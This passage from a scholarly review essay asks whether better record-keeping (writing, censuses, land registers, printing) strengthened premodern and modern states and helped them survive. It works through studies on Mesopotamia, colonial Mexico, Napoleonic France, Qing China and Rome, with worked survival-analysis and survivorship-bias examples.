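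The one effect that survived is that polities with written accounts also had more elaborate carved seals. Seals are record-keeping tools as well as evidence of administration, so this finding is close to circular. The image of the priest-king has a related problem because it is hard to separate from religious rule.

Halls and officials are also signs of only one way of governing. Heldring (2025), in *Historical Government*, used Seshat data to compare early states and found that some had no bureaucrats and nobody clearly in charge. He defines a state as a stable political community that provides public goods, which it can do without a palace. In some small northern towns of the early Bronze Age, for example, residents may have managed the granaries collectively, using seals and tokens. A measure based on monuments would understate the capacity of such towns.

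The study makes it plausible that written accounts helped temple cities administer labour and supplies on a larger scale. It doesn't establish how much the accounts contributed beyond the temples themselves.

### Writing, bureaucrats and councils

David Stasavage, a political scientist, studied the same problem in his 2021 chapter, *Biogeography, writing, and the origins of the state*, using Murdock and White's sample of 186 societies. According to Benati and colleagues' summary, he found that writing affected whether a society had a state about as much as living on land suited to cereals did. Writing seemed to have this effect by making bureaucrats and formal taxation more likely. He also found evidence that societies adopted writing when they had more use for it and when their neighbours already had it.

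Crop suitability helps with only part of the endogeneity problem. Rulers cannot change it, but if Mayshar and colleagues are right that cereals lead to states because they are easy to tax, differences in land would affect states through taxation as well as through writing. Literate neighbours raise a similar problem, since a society may borrow other things from an empire besides its script.

The sample's dates are also a problem. Benati and colleagues point out that most of it describes societies about five thousand years after Uruk's first tablets, so Stasavage's result is better evidence about the effects of borrowing a script when states were already common than about how the earliest states formed. The same applies to Opie and Atkinson's finding that writing arose mostly in societies that already levied taxes.

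Stasavage found that societies with writing were just as likely to have a governing council as those without it. This suggests that clerks can serve a council as readily as a king, and it counts against any simple claim that writing favours rule by one person. Writing might have been expected to make councils less common, since a king with his own clerks has less need to ask village leaders what their people can pay. However, we can't tell from the presence of a council how much power it had.

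### Printing and the recruitment of officials

Records can also improve a government by changing who works for it. In *The Written Word and Development of the State in China and Europe* (2023), Cheng Cheng, Stasavage and Yuhua Wang compare the effects of printing in the two regions. According to Benati and colleagues, the three argue that Buddhist monks in China developed woodblock printing while competing with Taoist and Confucian teachings. Governments of the Tang and Northern Song dynasties, between the seventh and twelfth centuries, then used the technique to build a large bureaucracy. Cheaper books let many more families educate a son for office.

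In medieval Europe, the Church had a near monopoly on the written word and no rival religion. Cheng and colleagues think this delayed both printing and the growth of states. In their account, states became more capable through a larger supply of educated officials rather than by counting households or fields.

China and Europe differed in so many other ways that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of printing. For instance, China had a long tradition of central administration, and its government might have expanded the bureaucracy with handwritten books, though more slowly. The argument about competition is still useful because it gives a reason for the spread of printing that does not depend on the strength of the state.

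### Silver in colonial Mexico

A change in silver refining in colonial Mexico comes closer to an experiment. In the 1550s, miners there began to use the patio process, mixing crushed ore with mercury to extract the silver. The Spanish Crown controlled the sale of mercury, so officials could estimate a mine's silver output from its mercury purchases. *Fiscal Legibility and State Development* uses this change to test whether rulers govern more directly when production suddenly becomes easier to observe.

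At the time, the Crown governed much of Mexico through private intermediaries. Many were encomenderos, Spaniards with a Crown grant to collect tribute from Indigenous communities. *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024), the published version of the study, describes such indirect rule as a bargain in which the ruler avoids the trouble of governing a distant district but gives up revenue and control to a powerful local elite.

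Suppose a district can yield 100 pesos a year. An encomendero sends the Crown 40 and keeps the rest. The Crown could instead pay its own official a salary of 20, but if nobody can check him, he may hide 50. That would leave the Crown with 30, so it does better to keep the encomendero. Now suppose the Crown learns roughly how much the district produces, so that the official can hide only 10. Direct rule then brings in 70, and the Crown has a reason to replace the encomendero.

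The same example shows why one improvement in information can lead to others. A census that stopped the official from hiding the last 10 pesos would bring the Crown another 10 a year. When the encomendero paid a fixed 40, the same census would have brought in nothing extra. Direct rule makes it worthwhile to collect more information, and more information makes direct rule work better. Two districts that start out otherwise alike could end up with very different governments because one of them had silver.

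The study tracks political institutions across districts of colonial Mexico. After the patio process arrived, direct rule grew more in mining districts than elsewhere, and over the long run the Crown also invested more in collecting information there. This supports the claim that information can come first and strengthen the state, and also the claim that strong states create records, since the investment followed direct rule.

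The main doubt is that the patio process, which let miners profit from poorer ore, made the mining districts more valuable as well as easier to monitor. A king might send more officials to a richer district even if he could measure its output no better than before. To isolate the effect of information, one would want a technique that revealed how much silver a mine produced without increasing that amount.

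### The map of France

A land register is a more direct attempt to make a country legible. In 1807 Napoleon's government began to survey every plot of land in France, recording its boundaries, owner and likely income. If a lack of information is what limits taxation, a survey on this scale should have raised much more revenue.

*The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026) analyses this register, usually called the Napoleonic cadastre, and argues that when politics is unstable, the effects of legibility may not extend beyond the local level. France was politically unstable during the survey. An emperor, three kings and a republic governed the country between the survey's start and its completion around 1850.

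One likely reason for a local effect is the way the French taxed land. The national government set a total and divided it among the departments, which divided their shares among the communes, which divided theirs among landowners. An accurate map could show that one farmer had been paying too little and his neighbour too much. Correcting this made the tax fairer within the commune, but the commune still owed the same amount. To collect more nationally, politicians in Paris had to vote for a higher total, and landowners had a lot of influence in the assemblies that voted on it.

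Rulers in Mexico and France differed in what they could do with better information. The Spanish Crown could remove an encomendero, but a French ministry with an excellent map still needed a political settlement before it could use the map to raise more revenue.

### What rounded ages reveal

Researchers have data on many more countries for the twentieth century, but to compare them they need a common measure of how much each government knows about its people. The number of censuses is not enough, because one government may count its people carefully while another fills in the forms by guesswork. In *Legibility and the Informational Foundations of State Capacity* (2017), Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang judged the quality of a census from the ages it records.

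People who do not know their exact age tend to give a round number. A woman who thinks she is about forty will say 40, though she may be 38 or 43. If many people do this, the census will show too many people aged 30, 35, 40 and 45, and too few aged 31 or 44. Demographers call this pattern age-heaping. Births rarely jump and fall every five years, so true ages follow a fairly smooth curve, and the peaks at round ages are almost certainly errors.

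A simple way to measure them is Whipple's index, which takes everyone whose recorded age is between 23 and 62. Eight of those forty ages end in 0 or 5, so an accurate census should find about a fifth of the people at them. Suppose a census counts 1,000 people in the range. If 200 give an age ending in 0 or 5, the index is 100, which indicates no heaping. If 320 do, the index is

320 ÷ 1,000 × 5 × 100 = 160.

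About 120 of the 800 people whose true ages don't end in 0 or 5 have rounded them, or roughly one in seven. If everyone gave a round age, Whipple's index would reach its maximum of 500. The United Nations treats age data that score below 105 as highly accurate. Lee and Zhang used a related measure, the Myers index, which checks all ten final digits.

The idea is that people learn and remember their exact age partly because officials keep asking for it. Birth certificates, school enrolment, military service and pensions all depend on it. In a remote district where people seldom deal with the state, a census taker may have to estimate ages from their faces. If the government has poor records of something as basic as age, its records of income and property are probably no better.

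Lee and Zhang found that countries whose censuses recorded ages more accurately tended to be better at collecting taxes and providing public goods. Their measure covers hundreds of censuses, but many countries appear only a few times, often a decade or more apart, so it is hard to tell whether better information came before better government.

The measure also reflects schooling. Economic historians use age-heaping to estimate how well people in the past could handle numbers, since someone who can subtract can work out an age from a year of birth. A government that builds schools will therefore reduce age-heaping even if it never improves its records. Since schools are a public good, the link between legibility and public goods may exist partly because providing public goods reduces age-heaping.

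### Registers, land and taxes

Thomas Brambor, Agustín Goenaga, Johannes Lindvall and Jan Teorell avoided this problem by recording which institutions governments set up. *The Lay of the Land* (2020), their study of 85 states since 1789, combines five indicators into an index of information capacity: a regular census, statistical yearbooks, a civil register of births and deaths, a population register, and a statistical agency. The index allows researchers to follow the same country for two centuries. But a government can formally set up an agency that produces little useful information, and age-heaping would be more likely to reveal this.

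Their paper is mainly about what causes information capacity. They found that it tended to rise when more people gained the vote, but not when political competition increased. This complicates studies of the effects of information capacity, because governments that extend the vote may also begin to spend more on schools and health. A researcher who overlooked the vote might credit a new population register with improvements that voters had demanded.

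Michelle D'Arcy and Marina Nistotskaya pay closer attention to the order of events in *State First, Then Democracy* (2017), using the quality of a country's land records to indicate how strong its state was when it became democratic. Countries that already had good records by then later provided public goods better. They argue that a state that knows who owns what can make everyone contribute, so voters can trust that their taxes will not simply cover for people who pay nothing. But because the study uses land records to represent state strength in general, the result would look the same if good courts or honest officials had improved public goods and the land register had merely existed alongside them.

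*No taxation without informational foundation* separates a state's capacity to gather information from its capacity to tax, instead of treating both as parts of one general strength. From statistics on many countries and detailed histories of Argentina and Chile, it finds that information capacity contributes to the growth of fiscal capacity. Having both kinds of evidence helps because a history can show officials using a particular register to assess a particular tax, while the statistics indicate whether the two countries are unusual. Neither method rules out that governments improved their records because they had already decided to raise taxes.

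*Public Infrastructure and Economic Development* (2022), by Jon Rogowski and colleagues, studies postal systems and economic growth across countries, so it provides little evidence on state capacity. Letters carried orders out to the provinces and reports back to the capital, but a post office may help merchants find customers without making the government any better at collecting taxes.

### Who gained, and what held rulers back

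The functions that improved with better information were mostly administration, public building and taxation. The evidence that coercion also improved is much weaker. Only the Mesopotamian study measured coercion separately from the rest of government, and it found no effect. But a list of households would clearly help a recruiting officer, so a study with data on conscription instead of walls and weapons might find one.

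Central authorities usually gained most from better records. In early Mesopotamia, few people could read and fewer could write, and those who could worked for the institutions that ruled the cities. Benati and colleagues note that merchants and others outside this elite began to keep private archives only after about 2000 BCE, more than a thousand years after the first tablets. Until then, a labourer whose rations a scribe had recorded wrongly could hardly have checked the account. In Mexico, the Crown gained at the expense of the encomenderos, but a ruler's higher revenue is not evidence that the communities that paid the tribute were better off under a royal official.

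The people with the most to lose could sometimes keep information from rulers. Benati and colleagues suspect that ordinary people had little chance to resist early writing, because it developed inside the state and few outsiders could use it. The printing press, by contrast, was available to anyone with enough money to buy one. But local elites in the ancient Near East kept considerable power even after writing spread. Rulers found it very hard to control governors who knew their own provinces better than the palace did, and a governor who wrote the only report on his province could decide what went into it.

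Elites could also stop a technology from spreading. The economist Jared Rubin argues that rulers in the Islamic world depended on religious authorities for their legitimacy, and that those authorities used this influence to block the printing press. Temple elites in Mesopotamia, by contrast, promoted writing, presumably because the scribes worked for them.

Language differences can limit what a government knows even when nobody deliberately resists. Broadstreet's *The origins of state capacity* describes Yusuf Magiya's research on several decades of taxation in the Ottoman provinces. He argues that ethnic diversity weakened the state because officials found it harder to collect accurate information from people who spoke other languages. A new register would not solve this problem by itself, since someone would still have to go from house to house and understand the answers.

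Governments may also fail to use good information. In *Measuring State Self-Legibility in the Digital Age*, Phillips studied how well governments know their own schools and health clinics by comparing what different official databases recorded about the same school. Places with more capable governments had more consistent records, which is the reverse causation that complicates all of this research. He found that "not much" happened when a school or clinic became legible. A ministry that learns a clinic has no nurse still has to find one, pay her and persuade her to move there.

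## Whether states with better records lasted longer

A capable state may still be short-lived. The Qin dynasty standardised China's script and registered households, yet it fell about fifteen years after unifying the country in 221 BCE. The Han dynasty took over much of the Qin administration and ruled for about four centuries, with one interruption. Testing whether records make states more fragile therefore requires comparing the lifespans of many states and knowing what records each kept at the time.

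The competing views make opposite predictions. Among states of equal size, those with poorer records should fail more often if states need information to hold together, but less often if records bring costs, resentment and dependence.

### The mismatch conjecture

Shin and colleagues proposed a version of the first prediction in 2020. Scale and information processing rise together in most, but not all, of the polities in the Seshat databank. They asked whether some collapses without an obvious outside cause happened to polities whose information processing never caught up with their size. Such a polity might lose track of what was happening in its own provinces or in the outside world, or better-informed rivals might outgrow it.

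Shin and colleagues' main example is the Mississippian societies, late prehistoric maize farmers of the American Midwest and Southeast, who repeatedly shifted between simple chiefdoms and larger ones with more levels of authority. Archaeologists usually attribute these shifts to quarrels over succession, defeats in war, and bad harvests that reduced a chief's tribute. Shin and colleagues accept that these causes may be sufficient, but suggest that a mismatch between aspects of a society's development could be a more general source of instability. They also cite the anthropologist Morton Fried, who thought that a society with unequal access to basic resources but no state to enforce it must be "one of the least stable models of organization".

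Fried's society lacks political control, which is different from lacking records. If any imbalance counts as a mismatch, a historian could find one in almost every state that fell, so a useful test has to define the mismatch before looking at which states fell.

Shin and colleagues also suggest that competition may have eliminated complex polities with an unbalanced set of traits, which would explain why the most complex polities in the data resemble each other. In that case, the empty parts of their graph would be evidence of failed states. But those parts would also be empty if no unbalanced large polity ever formed.

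They thought Seshat was too small to test the conjecture and left it for future research. A newer version of the dataset, already available when they published, had about twice as many observations but only 291 polities instead of 285. Six more polities add very few endings, and a study of survival depends heavily on the number of observed endings.

The test would be fairly simple if the data included enough polities that ended. Suppose polities of about a million people typically score 8 out of 10 on an index of record-keeping, and one of them scores 5, so its gap is −3. If the mismatch conjecture is right, polities with large negative gaps should be more likely to end in the following century. If records make states fragile, the risk should be higher for polities with large positive gaps. Both could be true, in which case polities with a gap near zero would be safest.

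Two later studies each provide half of what this test needs. One measured how a state's risk of ending changed as it aged, and the other tracked scale and information processing over time.

### Measuring the risk of ending

The first study uses survival analysis, a method that doctors apply to patients and engineers to machines. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the share of states existing at the start of a period that end during it. The table gives an example with 1,000 imaginary states.

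| Age in years | Still standing at the start | Ended during the period | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 50–100 | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| 100–150 | 720 | 216 | 30% |
| 150–200 | 504 | 202 | 40% |
| 200–250 | 302 | 121 | 40% |
| 250–300 | 181 | 72 | 40% |

The number of states that end peaks between the ages of 100 and 150, then falls only because fewer states are left. Each survivor still has a 40 percent chance of ending in the next fifty years.

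If the hazard rate were 10 percent in every row, a state aged 20 would be as likely to end as one aged 200. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) reports that an earlier study by Samuel Arbesman found this "ageless" pattern in 42 ancient empires. *Cliophysics*, a study of modern countries, found that in some of them the risk of political change was instead high when a government was new, then low, then high again.

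### Do states age?

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) calculated hazard rates for premodern states. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), they used 324 states from MOROS, the dataset that Kemp built, and repeated the analysis on 291 polities from Seshat. In both datasets, the risk of termination rose steeply for about two centuries after a state formed and then levelled off, much as in the table.

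Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* points out that the levelling off makes states unlike people, whose risk of dying doubles every six or seven years. The initial rise is surprising because differences between states tend to make the hazard rate fall. Suppose half of 1,000 states are weak, with a 50 percent chance of ending in each period, and half are strong, with a 10 percent chance. In the first period 300 end, a rate of 30 percent. Most of the survivors are strong, so in the next period only 170 of 700 end, or 24 percent, even though no state has become safer. A rising rate therefore suggests that something about states got worse with age, and the levelling off may be partly due to weak states ending first. However, the rise could be exaggerated if historians have forgotten many states that failed young.

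Scheffer and colleagues suggest four possible causes: environmental damage, increasing complexity, growing inequality, and institutions that let a few people take from the rest. Tainter's theory of falling returns would fit the second, and Kemp's theory of domination the last two. But their result is about age, so it does not show whether states with better records faced a higher or lower risk. According to Resilience, the team planned to study next what makes some states last longer.

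A state's archives usually grow as it ages, so if they gave strong protection, one might expect the risk to fall with age, or at least to rise less steeply. The steep rise is only limited evidence against strong protection, because soils, debts and elite rivalries also change over two centuries and could easily hide a protective effect.

Some evidence also suggests that societies can age without written records. "Resilience" describes research on the Pueblo farmers of the American Southwest, who went through crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 CE. In each crisis, the population, the maize harvest and the towns shrank while violence increased, and each recovery was slower than the one before. These farmers had no writing, so a growing bureaucracy of clerks can't have caused the slower recoveries.

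### What counts as an ending

Kemp's dataset now covers more than 440 states, from Egypt's first dynasties to 2021. Its dates are rough, and it counts both collapses and changes of government as endings. The changes of government include Rome's move from Republic to Empire and coups that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another, although the dataset marks such coups. Kemp had not yet recorded why each state ended, and he says that separating real collapses from changes of elite would be one of the most useful improvements he could make.

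The difference between a coup and a collapse is important in a study of record-keeping. Suppose good archives make it easier for a usurper to take over a working administration. States with good archives would then have more coups but fewer collapses. An analysis that counted both as endings might find no effect of archives, even if both effects were large.

Seshat often splits one state into several polities, which causes a similar problem. Wand and Hoyer (2022), in *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution*, note that it records the early, middle and late Roman Republic as three. To study steady growth, they joined such polities into continuous sequences. In each of 23 areas, they examined the sequence during which complexity first passed a set level. Sequences without a major break in political institutions averaged about 500 years, and those without a major cultural break lasted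 a little over a thousand. By the cultural definition, Egypt had one continuous sequence of more than 3,000 years, including the periods when no one ruled the whole country.

The choice of states could affect the answer too. Kemp left city-states out of MOROS, along with another thirty polities whose dates were too uncertain or which may not have been states. Among the thirty are the Indus Valley civilisation, Minoan Crete and the Maya, which all had scripts that later fell out of use. He also excluded Venice and the Papal States, which lasted for many centuries and left enormous archives. Kemp had good reasons to leave these five out of a general study of lifespans, but someone studying records would want to include them.

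### Adding records to the calculation

Suppose a researcher adds a column to MOROS for whether each state ever took a census. Simply comparing the lifespans of states with and without one would be badly misleading. In the table of imaginary states, 720 of the 1,000 reach the age of 100. Suppose all 720 take their first census at that age and it has no effect on how long they last. Every state with a census will still have lasted longer than every state without one. The census will seem to have added many decades to a state's life, but only because the other states ended before they could take one.

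The solution is to count a state's years before its first census as years without one, and to compare states of the same age. A researcher could then test whether, among states aged 100 to 150, those with a census ended less often. This requires knowing when each state began keeping each kind of record, which is harder to find out than whether it ever did.

The comparison would also have to allow for size, and the evidence on whether size helps a state last is mixed. *Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record* (2025) argues that larger centres survived longer because they could extract more from others, which also made them more unequal. That would complicate Kemp's view that inequality leads to collapse. However, the study is about settlements, which can outlast several states.

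Bennett (2022) simulated Old World states by computer in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* and found that very large states did not last correspondingly longer. A simulated state ends when a neighbour annexes it or when its population grows until too many people are competing for elite positions, which sets off a crisis. About 30 percent end in an internal crisis. These include all of the largest empires, because few rivals are strong enough to conquer them. The first states on an empty plain last about 500 years, but their successors start with more people and reach a crisis after about 200.

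In Bennett's model, competition among elites makes states collapse without an outside shock, on roughly the timescale that Scheffer and colleagues observed. The fact that large states sometimes fell apart without an invasion or drought is therefore only weak evidence for the mismatch conjecture. The conjecture needs evidence that states with poor information for their size fell apart more often.

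Jones (2021), in *Barbarigenesis and the collapse of complex societies*, explains Rome's decline by another imbalance, between wealth and military power. In his starting model, two players divide their resources between producing goods and fighting over them. If one has 10 units and the other 5, each does best by spending 3.75 on fighting. The richer player then produces 6.25 and the poorer one 1.25, but because they spend the same amount on fighting, they split the total equally, getting 3.75 each. The poorer player spends a larger share of its resources on fighting because it has less production to give up. Jones argues that peoples on Rome's borders likewise had more power than wealth and lived increasingly off the empire. If he is right, better records would have helped Rome only to the extent that they helped it turn wealth into soldiers.

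### Following scale and computation through time

*Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (Bae, Shimao and colleagues, 2026) tracks both quantities in the mismatch conjecture but does not measure how long states lasted. It uses Seshat data on 25 of the project's fixed regions from 3800 BCE to 1800 CE. Hajime Shimao and David Wolpert worked on both this paper and the 2020 one.

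Forty-seven variables were combined into two scores, scale and computation, for each region in each century where the data allowed. Scale again combines population, territory and the size of the largest settlement. Computation combines information systems, infrastructure, government and money, and is meant to capture a polity's ability to process information and exercise administrative control. A polity could therefore raise its computation score by appointing judges or building roads, without keeping better accounts. Each region traces a path on a graph of scale against computation.

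The model describes movement on this graph with two quantities, drift and diffusion. Drift is the average direction and speed of change from a given point. Diffusion is how widely the actual changes scatter around that average. Suppose regions at one point grow in scale by an average of 0.1 per century, and the standard deviation of the changes is 0.2. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 31 percent of the regions will have shrunk after a century. If drift and diffusion stay the same for four centuries, the average gain reaches 0.4, but the standard deviation only doubles, to 0.4, because random gains and losses partly cancel. After four centuries, only about 16 percent of the regions will be smaller than when they started. A region can therefore shrink in many individual centuries and still be likely to grow in the long run.

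Bae and colleagues found that the drift generally runs from low scale and low computation towards higher values of both. Diffusion is large across much of the low-scale part of the graph and smaller where both scores are high, so it was harder to predict what would happen to a small polity over the next century than to a large, well-administered one.

Diffusion measures how much changes in scale vary, counting gains as well as losses. It does not measure the risk of collapse, so it cannot show that good administration made large states stable. Suppose four chiefdoms change in scale by 0, 0, 1 and 2 units, while four empires each lose 1. The chiefdoms vary more, even though none of them shrank and every empire did.

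The scores also describe regions rather than individual states. If one dynasty overthrows another and governs the same territory in the same way, a state has ended but the region's scores hardly change. If a foreign empire annexes a small kingdom, the region's scores may jump just as the kingdom disappears. The upper limits on Seshat's codes for writing and money may also explain some of the low diffusion among large polities.

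Diffusion is low where scale and computation are both high, so even a real stabilising effect would be hard to attribute to information rather than scale. The mismatch conjecture is about large polities with low computation, but few of those exist, and Bae and colleagues warn that their estimates are less certain where observations are sparse.

### The case of Rome

Bae and colleagues also use the model to identify changes that were unusual for a region in a given position. They score each change by how improbable it was. A score of 2 means that, under the model, a change at least that far from the average has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring, and a score of 3 means a 1 in 1,000 chance. They call high-scoring changes "exogenous perturbations", but stress that the term doesn't mean the cause came from outside. A change may look improbable because of a war, a gap in the model or an error in the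 data.

They then look at the next reading. In a recovery-like episode, one reading is out of line with those before and after it, but the next one is close to what the model would have predicted from the start. In an "off-path" episode, the next reading is also far from the model's prediction.

Latium, the region around Rome, had two consecutive off-path episodes. Its scale increased sharply around 100 BCE. Around 1 CE, its computation increased sharply and its scale increased by a smaller amount. Rome had conquered much of the Mediterranean under the Republic, and it developed a larger administration as it became an empire under Augustus.

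This sequence fits the idea that war enlarges a state and administration follows. It also looks like a case of the mismatch conjecture, because Rome's scale grew faster than its computation, the Republic broke down in decades of civil war, and the government that emerged had better means of running an empire. In Kemp's dataset, this change of government counts as the end of a state, although Roman territory did not break up. But historians have other good explanations for the civil wars, such as soldiers' loyalty to generals who promised them land. The model's observations are a century apart, so it can't show whether poor administration contributed to the Republic's fall.

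Around 600 CE, Latium had a recovery-like episode, which Bae and colleagues associate with Lombard expansion and Italy's political fragmentation. A region's scores can recover because a new power takes it over, so the episode doesn't mean that the previous state regained its strength.

The end of Roman rule in the West suggests that these scores have little to do with collapse. Latium has no observation between 300 and 500 CE, so the model treats those two centuries, including the deposition of the last western emperor in 476, as a single step. That step did not have a similarly high improbability score, perhaps partly because the model allows for more change over two centuries than over one. Bae and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can miss long declines in which each step is plausible on its own.

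### Monitoring officials in a growing empire

The history of individual states can show more directly how a lack of information might weaken a government. The economist Tuan-Hwee Sng argued in 2014 that the size of late imperial China made it hard for emperors to control their officials. The Qing dynasty, which ruled from 1644 to 1912, depended on magistrates who often worked weeks' travel from Beijing and could extort extra payments from taxpayers. If the emperor also set high taxes, people might revolt, so he kept taxes low and the government small. Sng argued that growth in the population and economy during the eighteenth century weakened the state, because it gave officials more to take and the emperor more to watch.

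For example, suppose an emperor can inspect 100 counties a year, and a magistrate caught stealing loses the equivalent of 1,000 silver coins. With 500 counties, each has a one-in-five chance of inspection, so the expected penalty is 200 coins and a theft of 150 isn't worthwhile. With 1,000 counties, the chance is one in ten, the expected penalty is 100, and the same theft pays. If the counties also grow richer, there is more to steal in each. The emperor could hire more inspectors, but someone would have to check them too.

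The state grew too large to monitor itself, which is the kind of failure Shin and colleagues had in mind. Its example also shows that a state can produce many reports and remain poorly informed, since the magistrates who wrote them were the people the emperor needed to check.

The Qing case is less clear as evidence about survival. The dynasty lasted 268 years, well past the age at which Scheffer and colleagues found that risk levels off. It survived huge rebellions in the nineteenth century and fell only after several defeats by foreign powers. Poor monitoring may have left it with too little revenue to deal with these threats, but a single case can't show how much longer the dynasty would have lasted with better information.

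### What happens in a crisis

Comparing states that faced a crisis avoids part of this problem, because all of them came under stress. In *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) describe CrisisDB, a Seshat database of 168 crises from prehistory to the industrial age. They built it because earlier research had relied on a few famous cases, such as the fall of Rome. It records possible causes of each crisis, consequences such as warfare and epidemics, and reforms such as constitutional changes.

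The consequences varied widely and were uncorrelated with one another. For example, a society that suffered an epidemic was not noticeably more or less likely to suffer the others. Hoyer and colleagues conclude that there was no typical crisis and that the outcomes were largely unpredictable. This is a reason for caution about theories in which one factor, whether inequality, complexity or poor information, makes crises worse in every respect.

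The summary of CrisisDB does not mention any measure of record-keeping. But CrisisDB belongs to the same project as Seshat's data on writing and administration, so a researcher could combine the two to examine whether states with better records suffered less damage in crises.

Because the outcomes are uncorrelated, the researcher would have to decide in advance which one matters. If records affected none of ten possible outcomes and the researcher tested each at the 5 percent significance level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The database also contains only crises, so it might show that records helped a state recover, but not whether they prevented crises elsewhere.

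### Scripts that disappeared

Records may affect whether a state survives, but the fall of a state can also destroy its records. Scribes in the palaces of Mycenaean Greece used a script called Linear B to list sheep, bronze, land and workers' rations. Invaders, rebels or earthquakes destroyed most of the palaces around 1200 BCE, and the script disappeared with them. Greeks apparently did not write again until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet some four centuries later.

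Cases like Greece after 1200 BCE can mislead a statistical study. Greece then had small communities and no writing, so it adds to the correlation between weak states and poor records, but the weakness came first. Definitions can also mislead. Jones quotes a description of collapse that includes declining investment in art, literature and literacy. If a loss of literacy is part of the definition of collapse, then a finding that literacy falls during collapses is circular.

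Linear B was probably vulnerable because so few people used it. Nearly all the surviving texts are palace accounts written by a small number of scribes, who had little reason to teach the script once there was no palace to employ them. The Hittite empire in Anatolia, which fell at about the same time, had two scripts. Its scribes wrote the state's archives in cuneiform on clay tablets, and that tradition ended when the capital fell. But stone carvers also used a hieroglyphic script on public monuments, and rulers of the smaller kingdoms that followed kept using it for about five hundred years.

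This suggests that a script is more likely to survive if people use it in several places and for several purposes. If a crisis has a 30 percent chance of destroying any one archive, and the risks are independent, it will destroy all five of a state's archives only about 0.2 percent of the time. But the Mycenaean palaces' risks were not independent, because the palaces depended on similar economies and the same small profession of scribes. Most of them fell within a few decades of each other. Copies in different cities offer much less protection when one crisis can close every school for scribes.

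*A molecular clock for writing systems* (Fukui, 2026) studies the loss of scripts using a database of 300 writing and notation systems, of which 142 are extinct. In its survival analysis, scripts used under colonial rule had a hazard of extinction about five times as high as others, after adjusting for the type of script, its function and who used it. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 2 to 14, because only 31 scripts had colonial contact. The same kind of model could test the mismatch conjecture, with states as the cases and record-keeping as one of the variables.

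Fukui's findings also show that a script can disappear because a government is strong. Between 1500 and 1900, about nine scripts died out per century, compared with a background rate of about two. The replacements that Fukui ranks as most destructive happened between 1928 and 1940, when Turkey adopted the Latin alphabet and Soviet authorities imposed Cyrillic across Central Asia. Neither state was collapsing. Some of the attributions to empires need care, however, because the scripts that Fukui says the Spanish Empire eliminated seem to include Isthmian, an ancient Mexican script whose last known inscriptions are about a thousand years older than the conquest.

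Fukui's main results concern political power, so they don't show how much wide literacy helped a script to survive. It is harder still to say whether wide literacy helps a state to survive. Literate subjects can check a tax assessment or keep local government going when the capital falls, but they can also organise a revolt. In Italy, knowledge of writing extended well beyond the imperial government, to the Church, landowners and town notaries. This did not save the Western Empire, but it made Italy easier for later rulers to govern. The Ostrogothic kings who took Italy in the 490s employed Roman officials to write their letters, and in 643 the Lombard king Rothari had his people's laws written down in Latin.

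## Whether the patterns come from the records rather than the societies

Historians know most about the states that kept written records. Scribes left lists of kings, dates of battles and complaints about famine. For a kingdom without writing, archaeologists may have only a burnt hall and a change in pottery style. A comparison of literate and non-literate states can therefore show differences that exist only in the evidence.

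### Failures that left no trace

Suppose that ten literate and ten non-literate states each collapse once, and that historians detect nine of the collapses in the literate states, because chroniclers described them, but only four of the others.

| | Literate states | Non-literate states |
|---|---|---|
| Actual collapses | 10 | 10 |
| Collapses detected | 9 | 4 |
| Apparent rate of collapse | 90% | 40% |

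A researcher who counts undetected collapses as survivals will conclude that literate states were more than twice as likely to collapse. A larger sample would make the researcher far more confident in this mistake without correcting it. With a thousand states of each kind, the researcher would count 900 collapses among literate states and 400 among the others.

Dividing each count by its detection rate would give the true number, since 9 ÷ 0.9 and 4 ÷ 0.4 both equal 10, but nobody knows the real detection rates. A more practical remedy is to count only signs that archaeologists can find in either kind of state, such as abandoned towns. But the study would miss a coup in which the new king moved into the old palace.

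This bias favours the view that records make states fragile, so a finding that literate states collapsed more often would be suspect. The opposite finding would be more convincing because it would have emerged despite the bias.

Seshat's treatment of small societies probably has a similar effect. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Equinox2020 Seshat Data Release* that where an area held many independent villages or chiefdoms, coders describe one typical polity for the whole area. This polity often corresponds to an archaeological culture, and a culture identified by its pottery can outlast dozens of chiefs. If a researcher treats the culture's dates as the lifespan of a single polity, societies without writing will look more durable than they were.

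### States missing from the list

Some states are missing from the data, and they are likely to be the ones that failed young. *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* (Wand, 2024) gives several reasons. A state that lasted only a few years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find. Historians may also classify it as an uprising or an interlude, as they might with the eleven-year Commonwealth of England. A short-lived state may also have begun and ended between two of Seshat's sampling dates.

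Wand asked whether such gaps could explain Scheffer and colleagues' finding that states become more likely to end during their first two centuries. The model assumes that the risk of ending never changes, but that historians are more likely to know about a state the longer it lasted. The number of recorded states with a lifespan of t years is then proportional to

e^(−at) × (1 − e^(−bt)).

Here a is the yearly risk that a state ends, and b sets how quickly a state becomes likely to enter the record. The method is Bayesian in that it includes a prior belief about which states historians tend to find.

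For example, if 1,000 states last 200 years on average, and a and b are both 1/200, historians have a 22 percent chance of knowing about a state that lasted 50 years and a 63 percent chance of knowing about one that lasted 200. They find 500 of the 1,000 states.

| Age at ending | States that ended | Of these, states recorded | Real hazard rate | Apparent hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 221 | 24 | 22% | 5% |
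| 50–100 | 172 | 53 | 22% | 11% |
| 100–150 | 134 | 62 | 22% | 15% |
| 150–200 | 104 | 61 | 22% | 17% |
| 200–250 | 81 | 55 | 22% | 18% |
| 250–300 | 63 | 47 | 22% | 19% |

The recorded states seem to grow more fragile for two centuries and then level off, even though the real risk is constant. Scheffer and colleagues reported the same pattern.

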